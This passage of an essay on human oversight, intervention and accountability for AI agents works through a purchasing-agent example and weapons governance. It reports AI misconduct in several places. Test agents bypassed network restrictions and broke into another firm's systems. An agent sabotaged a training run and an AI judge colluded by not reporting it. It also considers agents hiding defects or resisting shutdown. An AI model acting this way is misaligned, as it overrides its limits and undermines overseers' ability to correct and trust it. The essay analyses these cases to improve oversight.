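| A second AI that halts the first | Yes | No | No | No | Control | No |
| A new instruction | Yes | Only if it is temporary | Yes, if it responds to a risk | Probably intervening | Control | No |
| Retraining next month | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful | Oversight that leads to new control | No |

None of the seven cases counts as an intervention under every definition. Even pressing the stop button, which many people would consider the clearest example, doesn't count under Herrmann's definition. It also doesn't undo the payment that has already cleared. Carey and Everitt suggest that shutdown should ideally end a system's influence on the world and return control responsibly to the user. By that standard, the agent has not fully shut down until someone has dealt with the parts on their way to the warehouse.

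Approval is the weakest candidate for an intervention, although companies often present it as their main form of human involvement. The manager who clicks "approve" lets the agent do what it had already proposed. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely confirms a predetermined decision gives an automated process only a "veneer" of oversight. Whether the manager has enough time and information to refuse is a separate question about the conditions for effective oversight.

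Declining to approve is harder to classify because it may involve no action at all. On accounts like Woodward's, an omission can be a cause, as when a gardener's failure to water a plant kills it. A manager's failure to approve an order can likewise cause a shortage, even if the manager was asleep. But the effect of inaction depends on the software's default. If large orders wait for approval, a sleeping manager blocks them. On the night of the obsolete part, orders went through unless someone cancelled them, so the manager's inaction let the order through.

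The conclusion about the spending limit applies to the software that enforces it. However, a person who lowers the limit from 10,000 to 5,000 euros after a bad purchase does intervene, according to Gaube and colleagues. Pearl's definition also counts this as an intervention, because the change alters one of the system's equations. When the software blocks a 6,000-euro order a week later, it is working normally.

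Most of the definitions exclude the second AI only because it isn't human, although it may be the only thing fast enough to stop an order at night. Qin and colleagues would count its halt as an intervention. A firm that relies on a second AI could therefore claim that its purchasing agent is subject to intervention, but not that a human can intervene.

Retraining creates a similar problem for broad definitions. If a policy requires only that people be able to intervene, and "intervene" includes retraining, the firm could comply by retraining the agent once a month, even if nobody could cancel an order.

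## When a person's power to intervene is real

The duty manager had permission to cancel the order for the obsolete part and a working cancel button, but read the alert too late. The firm could still have told an auditor that a human was able to intervene. Researchers and regulators have tried to specify what else a person needs to be able to intervene in practice.

### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer can do this reliably only with causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects, so a stop button that isn't connected to anything provides none. The overseer must also know enough to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Self-control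 is the ability to decide on that action and carry it out, and having fitting intentions means wanting to do so.

Self-control includes being able to pay attention. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer fails this condition through no fault of their own. So does a manager whose firm expects them to work all day and read alerts all night.

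Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible. So if the firm could not fairly hold the manager responsible for letting the order through, it did not have an effective overseer that night.

Good design can help with some of these conditions more than others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 design study, recommends stimulating tasks and more autonomy for overseers, which may also improve their intentions. But it notes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

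Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but separate whether the overseer is capable of acting from whether the intervention is feasible in the circumstances, given its cost, effort and risk. If the supplier charged 3,000 euros for every cancellation, the manager would have the same button and skills but would probably let more doubtful orders through. Capability also includes coordination. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that responsibility could become diffused between two formally designated overseers.

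A manager may also have good reasons not to intervene. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Independence is the paper's most useful addition, because a manager whose bonus depends on full shelves has a reason not to cancel orders, even if the cancel button works well. The paper cites Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it.

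Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that someone has used the power to stop a system, or has tested that power under independent observation. They want a company that has done neither to admit it. This is sensible, though they concede that the theories behind their proposals do not show that they would work.

### Control while everyone is asleep

An older account doesn't require anyone to be watching. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted a precise definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. They thought having a person "in the loop" was not enough, because the person's task might be to press a button whenever a light came on.

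Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The purchasing agent may have made a similar mistake if it ordered the part because stock was low. Low stock usually means the warehouse needs more, but not if nobody uses the part any longer.

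The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. This person need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Responsibility for the 02:14 order might similarly trace back to whoever let the agent buy parts unsupervised at night.

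Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat both conditions as necessary and count the people around the software as part of the system. An agent that reliably refused to buy useless parts could therefore meet both conditions while the manager slept. A worse agent might also meet them if an alert manager reliably cancelled its mistaken purchases. On this view, human oversight is one way to make a system respond to the right reasons, and the firm needs it most where the software does not respond to them on its own.

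Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whose reasons matter. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that even an agreed set of reasons may not favour a single action. If one supplier is cheaper and another more reliable, and neither advantage outweighs the other, the tracking condition doesn't determine which one the firm's agent should have picked. Kozlovski argues that this underdetermination is a problem for tracing too.

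### Seventeen minutes and a ten-minute window

Gaube and colleagues and Rosenbacke and colleagues both recognise that an intervention can come too late. The condition is easy to state exactly. If R is the time between an agent's action and the moment its effect becomes irreversible, a person can intervene after the action only if:

detection + understanding + decision + execution < R

Detection lasts from the system's action until the person notices it. Understanding then lasts until they know what is wrong, decision until they choose what to do, and execution until the intervention takes effect.

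For the 02:14 order, R was ten minutes, and detection alone took 17. The table compares that night with two imaginary ones.

| | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Execution | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager reads the alert at 02:31 | 17 min | – | – | – | At least 17 min | No |
| The manager reads it at 02:20 and has to look up the part | 6 min | 2 min | 1 min | 1 min | 10 min | No |
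| A phone call wakes the manager and says that the part is obsolete | 3 min | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min | 6 min | Yes |

In the second case, the manager reads the alert with four minutes left and still fails, because the cancellation arrives just as the window closes.

The firm also has to allow for nights when a stage runs late. Suppose it divides the ten minutes among the four stages, and each stage keeps to its share 95 per cent of the time. If the delays are independent, all four keep to their shares only 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of the time. The firm may meet the ten-minute limit somewhat more often than this because a quick stage can make up for a slow one, but it can't assume a 95 per cent success rate.

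Alerts can also queue. If one arrives every two minutes and the manager needs three minutes to deal with each, a new alert will wait about ten minutes once the agent has been busy for 20 minutes. From then on, even a manager who is awake, well informed and willing to act will miss every deadline.

Understanding what is happening can be the slowest stage of an intervention. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

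For some actions, R is zero. If an agent emails the payroll file to a supplier, nobody can act quickly enough afterwards to prevent the disclosure, so a person has to approve the email before it goes out.

### What regulators ask of a reviewer

EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the SCHUFA case concerned this restriction. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European regulators said in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Under their guidance, the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

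Authority and competence roughly match the causal power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. But the guidance gives no minimum time for a review, so a bank could assign a senior, well-trained reviewer 400 loan applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act leaves "meaningful" open but lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. The words "in the taking of the decision" suggest that a later appeal can't make up for the lack of human involvement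 in the original decision, and the Act provides for appeals separately.

Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI covers agents' actions generally. It advises companies to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also recommends approval requests that are easy to understand, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether the oversight works.

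This comes closer than the European or UK wording to giving the reviewer enough time to intervene, because an irreversible action is held until the reviewer decides. But a checkpoint works only if the reviewer considers the request, and the framework does not set a pass mark for its audits.

### How well people catch mistakes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to have discretion or to make a meaningful contribution. Green compared these expectations with earlier experiments and concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies required. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that people could oversee a particular algorithm before relying on them to do it. His review predates today's agents, but few of the rules above require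 such evidence.

Later experiments mostly support his concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 45 per cent.

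Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with help from a chatbot. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those given correct advice. Because nobody worked without the chatbot, the trial can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing good advice.

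*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. However, combining them tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight, because companies have most reason to use AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

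Most of these experiments involve single recommendations. Evidence on agents comes mainly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. This rate alone does not show whether users are rubber-stamping requests, because it does not show which ones they refuse. Suppose users approve 930 of 1,000 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 are harmful. The 70 refusals could include all 50 harmful requests or none of them.

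Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of the same agent. In about 20 per cent of sessions, new users let it work without approving each action, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to watch the agent and intervene when necessary instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The data do not show how many harmful actions either group missed.

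Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve an agent's work all day get tired, lose track of what it is doing and get less practice doing the work themselves. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when training the next model, tired reviewers may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

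Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, which are weak evidence about how people review purchases. Its most direct evidence of lost skill comes from a medical study that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also cites. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

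Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They are probably right that authorising these actions is harder than evaluating search results, but that doesn't mean people can't learn to do it.

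Their practical suggestions don't depend on settling that dispute. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. A company could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the purchasing firm slipped 20 fake orders for obsolete parts into a month's approvals and the manager stopped 12, it would learn much more than from an approval rate. It would need to keep the other eight from reaching a supplier. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse such monitoring to evaluate staff, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

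### Human control or human judgment

Governments have argued for more than a decade about what these conditions should be for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British campaign group Article 36 put "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate by proposing it as a legal requirement for individual attacks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

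American officials defended their wording in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. They said people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. They also pointed out that an operator might have full control of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex. The time condition partly supports their case for judgment without manual control. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the crew has to exercise judgment earlier, when it switches the system on.

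Critics can reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum, and that the government using the weapon decides what is appropriate. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it implies that some control is too weak to count. Its supporters want a person to be responsible for each attack, but disagree about what this involves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some scholars require a human decision shortly before every attack, while another thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deploying the weapon. They themselves accept that people can exercise control at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon.

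UN negotiators have tried to combine the two phrases. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Whether a weapon fits that description therefore depends on what counts as intervention. If clicking "approve" counts, a weapon that cannot fire without a click does not fit, even if the operator has two seconds to decide.

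The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a UN committee. The United States and Russia had first forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The wording of the Pentagon's directive may also change. President Trump ordered an update in June, but the government had not published one by late September, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

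Governments at the talks reached a partial compromise on 21 November. They told the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but decisions at the talks require consensus.

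Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that under the draft at about two in the morning, governments were still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold clearly favours a treaty and calls the result a setback, but the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called it a significant step forward.

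### One target every 86 seconds

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve. Kozlovski puts Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military, in this category. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

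An average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone had to check each one. If 100 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent 2.4 hours on every target. Planners may also have chosen and checked many of the targets weeks before the war. But some reviews may have taken much less than 86 seconds, and even a long review is of little use if the intelligence is out of date. To judge whether people had real control, an investigator would need to know how long each reviewer had, how recent the information was and how many recommendations the reviewers rejected.

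One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The denial is compatible with some of these reports, because software can work as designed and still recommend the wrong target if its data are old.

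The explanations also point to different failures of oversight. If the intelligence was outdated, the reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge, however much time they had. If someone ignored a warning, some people had the knowledge but may have lacked the authority to stop the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

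## Accountability as a duty to answer to someone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines an actor as accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many computer scientists have since adopted this definition. If the Pentagon publishes its findings on the strike in Minab, the public will know more about what went wrong, but publication alone would not make anyone accountable in Bovens's sense.

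Bovens made the definition narrow on purpose. People also call an organisation accountable when they mean only that it is open, fair or well run. He thinks this broad sense is essentially contested, as Gallie thought "democracy" was, and too loose to measure. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls the broad sense a virtue and the narrow one a mechanism. A dishonest official who must testify before a parliamentary committee is subject to the mechanism without having the virtue.

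### The parts of the definition

The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a manager, a court, an audit office or a journalist, so a company that posts a safety report online for anyone to read has not yet answered to a forum. The forum doesn't have to be the actor's principal. A court can call a minister to account even though it never delegated anything to the minister.

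Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. They ask for different information and apply different standards. He calls this the problem of many eyes. After the 02:14 order, the firm's directors might ask why nobody had checked the purchase, while a court hearing the supplier's claim would mainly ask whether there was a contract.

The actor must be obliged to answer, but the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The actor must also justify what it did. The head of purchasing could inform the directors that the agent had a limit of 10,000 euros a month, but justifying the arrangement would mean explaining why a limit seemed enough. The directors must then be able to ask questions and reach a verdict, which may be favourable.

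Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens thinks the actor must at least face the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries get results without the power to punish anyone. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg distinguishes between punishing people for what they did and punishing them for refusing to explain it, and his definition requires only the power to do the latter. Under a rule based on that definition, a head of purchasing who fully and honestly explained a foolish decision would not be punished.

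Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what someone has already done, although people who expect to be questioned may behave better beforehand. This distinguishes it from other forms of control, such as a spending limit on an agent's purchases, which the payment service enforces without anyone having to explain anything.

### Responsibility, liability and traceability

In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) imagine leaving a cleaning robot in a room with a vase and coming back an hour later to find the vase in pieces. They ask what caused the damage, who is responsible and who is liable. The robot may have hit the vase, or a cat may have come in through a window someone left open. If an attacker had taken over the robot, its owner might be liable for not installing security updates. These answers don't establish whether anyone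 has to explain themselves to anyone else.

Responsibility means that an outcome, or a duty to prevent it, is properly ascribed to someone. The person accountable for the outcome can be someone else. For example, a minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake that a civil servant is responsible for, even if the two have never met.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault. If the purchasing firm owes the supplier 8,000 euros, it can settle the invoice without explaining the order to anyone.

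Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what happened and who authorized it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reconstructed about 17,600 actions by an OpenAI test agent that broke into its systems in July 2026. The reconstruction did not oblige anyone to justify the decisions behind the incident. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse them, and had relied on containment that failed.

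### Blame that a judge can prove

*Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) gives cryptographers a definition of the term precise enough for mathematical proofs. The definition applies to protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages in, for example, an election or an auction. It includes a judge, possibly a computer program, who examines the evidence the protocol leaves behind. The judge must never wrongly blame anyone. If the protocol misses its goal because someone broke the rules, the judge must also be able to blame the culprits, as precisely as the designer has specified.

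When they analysed existing protocols for signing contracts, voting and running auctions, they found unexpected weaknesses, including one that made a protocol unusable in practice. They also proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. With verifiability alone, voters can tell that a count is wrong but not who falsified it.

The definition works for some of the purchasing firm's problems. If every order must carry a signed grant and the filter agent forges one, a judge can use the signatures to blame the agent. But the 02:14 order had a valid grant and was within the budget. A judge who applied only those two rules would correctly blame nobody, even though the order filled the firm's warehouse with useless parts.

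Even where someone did break the rules, the judge may not find every culprit. *Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2018) shows that when several parties misbehave, with or without coordinating, identifying all of them is impossible under realistic assumptions, partly because they may communicate through channels that the judge can't see.

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, propose a more general definition that covers automatic punishment as well as punishment by an authority. A payment system that confiscated a deposit whenever an agent overspent could count as accountability under this definition. It would not meet Bovens's definition, because the agent's owner would lose the money without a chance to explain and nobody would have judged the case.

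### A causal graph of the 02:14 order

In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) start from a premise shared by the various definitions of accountability, that people can only be accountable for outcomes they could have affected. They represent this with structural causal models, the sets of equations Pearl uses to describe interventions. An engineer picks an event, lists the people and companies who might have to answer for it, chooses a definition of accountability, and checks whether the model contains the causal links the definition requires. If any are missing, the engineer changes the system.

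For the purchasing firm, the event is the delivery of the obsolete parts. Suppose an operations director had decided that alerts would arrive as silent messages. A small graph then has these arrows:

- head of purchasing's grant → order ← developer's design
- order → duty manager's response ← operations director's choice of alert
- duty manager's response → cancellation ← supplier's time limit
- order → delivery ← cancellation

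The parts arrive if the agent orders them and nobody cancels the order in time. The arrows lead back from the delivery to five parties, each of whom could have prevented it.

| Party | What could have prevented the delivery | What a forum could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | A grant limited to parts still in use | Why did the grant give only an amount and a general purpose? |
| Developer | A check for obsolete parts | Why was there no check, and did the firm know? |
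| Operations director | A telephone call instead of a message | Why rely on a silent message at two in the morning? |
| Duty manager | Reading the alert soon after it arrived | What were you doing at 02:15, and what did your job require? |
| Supplier | A half-hour cancellation period | Probably nothing, unless the contract promised one |

The supplier's row shows why causation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A longer cancellation period would have saved the firm 8,000 euros, but the supplier had no duty to offer one. Kacianka and Pretschner hold a party responsible only if it had committed to act in a certain way and the outcome would not have happened had it done so. Accountability also requires enough evidence to show this, and a principal who can demand an explanation. Someone therefore has to write down what the duty manager should do at night. If no one expected the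 manager to be awake, the arrow from the manager's response to the cancellation is weak grounds for blaming the manager.

Missing arrows also show who cannot be held accountable for an outcome. The accounts clerk who paid the invoice a week later could not have affected the delivery, so nobody can sensibly ask the clerk to account for it. In one of the self-driving car designs that Kacianka and Pretschner compare, the safety driver cannot influence the car at all. A company that chose this design could not hold the driver accountable for the car's path.

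Asking whether the outcome would have happened without a given factor fails to identify causes when two faults are each sufficient for the outcome. If the cancel button had also been broken that night, an alert manager could not have stopped the delivery, and fixing the button would not have helped while the manager slept. Under this test, neither fault would count as a cause. Kacianka and Pretschner use a more elaborate definition that Joseph Halpern and Pearl designed to handle such cases.

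A forum still has to decide whom to call to account. Bovens describes four options: treat the organisation as a single actor, question whoever is at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. A court would probably treat the firm as a single actor, while an internal inquiry might go through the table row by row. Bovens considers judging people by their own contribution the fairest option, but it requires the forum to work out who did what.

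### What a perfect log still lacks

Many engineers respond to a demand for accountability by building a log. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) list the technologies that researchers present as contributions to accountability in medicine, including event loggers, records of where data came from, and blockchains. They find that the loggers and data records provide only traceability.

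Ordinary logs often fall short of even that. The cleaning robot might record each time something pressed its bumper. If it normally hits a wall every 30 seconds when crossing the room, or every five seconds when turning, a collision after 15 seconds suggests that it hit the vase, but it may instead have hit the cat, which then jumped into the vase.

But suppose the purchasing firm had an unalterable log of every input to the agent, every step it took, and the exact time when the manager read the alert. A forum could get nearly all the information it needed about what happened from this log. Under Bovens's definition, the firm would still lack a forum, someone obliged to appear before it, and a justification. The log would record the limit of 10,000 euros, but not why anyone thought that was safe unless someone had written down their reasons, and even then a forum would need a person to ask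 about them. The log would also contain no verdict and lead to no consequences. If the firm kept it for seven years and nobody opened it, nobody would have answered for the agent's actions, even though every one of them could be traced.

One sentence in the firm's policy could supply most of what is missing: "The head of purchasing explains any useless order above 1,000 euros to the finance director within a week, and the finance director may lower the agent's limit or withdraw it." The finance director would need the log to check the explanation. Kacianka and Pretschner suggest choosing a definition of accountability first and then working out which data a forum would need. That order can also show which data the firm can safely leave out.

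### Whether an AI agent can be accountable

Such a policy names two people, but some proposals for networks of agents assign accountability to the agents themselves. Tomašev and colleagues include a transfer of accountability in their definition of delegation. They write that agents answer for everything they have been granted and can't avoid accountability by blaming subcontractors. If agent A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, then A claims against B, and B claims against C.

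They recognise that a long chain can create an "accountability vacuum", because nobody can expect the person at the start to audit every agent further down. At set points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent must therefore either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

These rules determine which agent answers to which, but not who covers the liabilities of an agent with no money or legal standing. If the purchasing agent "assumes full liability" for a sub-agent's mistake, its owner, its developer or an insurer has to provide the money. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to deposit money before they start work, which raises the same question of whose money it is. Their proposal makes sense as a way to allocate claims among the companies that run the agents, but taken literally, it could leave accountability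 with a program that nobody can sue.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, denies that today's AI systems can be accountable at all. A scientist who loosens an error check to make a failed simulation finish knows that colleagues may find out and that it could end a career. An agent that does the same may predict the consequences of its actions very well, but it has no career to lose and bears none of those consequences. Engineers may retrain it or switch it off, but this changes a piece of equipment, and the threat of either did not restrain the agent when it acted.

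DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", because the consequences of an agent's decision fall on the people and organisations around it. Legal liability gives those organisations a reason to be careful, but something still has to stop a bad action when it happens. He therefore thinks companies should often govern agents more like critical infrastructure than like moral actors, with narrow permissions, test environments, independent approval of risky changes and a way to undo those changes. He admits that this resembles ordinary operations safety. That is probably a strength, since companies already know how to do much of it.

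Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) take the contrary view in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, where they treat a self-driving car as the party that owes an account. Its video and log data are the account, and grounding the fleet is a sanction. But they require the principal to be a person or company with legal standing. A year later, Kacianka and Pretschner also required the accountable party to be a natural or legal person, which rules out the car.

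The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that machines can be accountable. In their view, a program can be a source of moral good or harm if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its own state and adapts how it behaves, whether or not it has a mind. It would then be accountable but not responsible, because responsibility requires intentions. People could respond by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders also worried that people who insisted on finding a human culprit would overlook harms that no individual intended.

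An AI agent could plausibly meet several of Bovens's conditions. It can explain its actions and answer follow-up questions, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what happened inside it. The disagreement is mainly about consequences. Floridi and Sanders can count deletion as a consequence for the program, while DeBardeleben regards it as something engineers do to a tool. DeBardeleben's view fits Bovens's account better, because Bovens expects actors to anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust their conduct. Without that anticipation, correcting a program is closer to repair, which is useful but does not establish who deployed the program in the warehouse.

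Future systems might care about their own survival or reputation, and the threat of punishment could then influence them. DeBardeleben accepts this possibility but points out that such a system would also have a reason to hide its defects or resist shutdown. A firm would be unwise to make an agent accountable by giving it these concerns.

### When the developer is also the judge

Naming a company as the accountable party does not help much if the company answers only to itself. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that the world governs most advanced AI this way. Developers set their own risk thresholds, run the tests and decide whether to release the model. Sawaf objects that governing, like refereeing, requires two parties, so a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all.

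On this view, better internal tests can't solve the problem, because even the most capable auditor can't independently verify the company that employs them. Sawaf adds that when a model evaluates its own behaviour, a fault in the model may also distort the evaluation. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic that support this concern. An AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and a separate AI judge that shared the objection declined to report it.

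Sawaf's argument is stronger against a model that checks itself than against a company that checks its model, because some people in a company can judge others. In Bovens's account of hierarchies, middle managers are both a forum to which their staff answer and actors who answer to their own superiors. An internal auditor who reports to the board can question the head of purchasing about the 02:14 order and reach a conclusion that the head of purchasing dislikes, even though both work for the same firm.

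Sawaf cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 because it made auditors more independent of the American companies they audit. The Act also relies on internal checks, requiring managers to assess their company's financial controls. Larger companies must then have an outside auditor examine those controls.

Internal audit is weakest when the whole leadership wants the same thing. Sawaf cites a press report that OpenAI went ahead with plans to allow adult content after its safety staff had warned against them. An auditor who reports to the board can do little if the board favours a release, so the company must also answer to a forum it cannot overrule.

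*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Bovens's conditions to compare the accountability of six arrangements for governing AI or proposed as models for it. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence before approval, holds public advisory meetings and can withdraw a product. He rates the EU AI Act as strained, partly because it relies heavily on companies' assessments of their own high-risk systems. Voluntary commitments by leading AI developers fail all three conditions he tests: information, debate and judgement. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest that a strong external forum can coexist with self-reporting, since the FDA depends heavily on manufacturers' reports once a device is on sale.

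A legal duty to report can be enforced, even if, as Sawaf would reply, a regulator who relies on such reports still depends on the company's cooperation. Tax offices also rely on people to declare their income, but they can investigate and fine those who lie. Sawaf's stronger argument is that regulators who see only reports cannot stop a harmful action while it is happening. He proposes an independent layer of software between an AI system and its users, which would monitor everything that passes between them and apply public rules at machine speed.

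Whoever ran that layer would also make mistakes and need a forum to answer to. Sawaf wants the layer's decisions to be open to inspection, but the people inspecting them might not have the power to judge them. In Bovens's description of parliamentary government, civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to the voters, so ministers and parliament are judged as well as judging others. A firm can build the lower part of such a chain itself. Its auditor could question the head of purchasing within days of the 02:14 order, and the board could question the auditor. If the supplier sued for its 8,000 euros, a court might take a year to decide, but the firm could not overrule it.

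## Whether an outcome can leave no one accountable

Some philosophers think a machine can cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anybody. They call this a responsibility gap. If they are right, the purchasing firm could have complete logs, clear grants of authority and a finance director ready to ask questions, and still find that everyone involved in the 02:14 order has a good excuse.

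### Why a learning machine might leave nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known version of the argument that an outcome can leave no one accountable. The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

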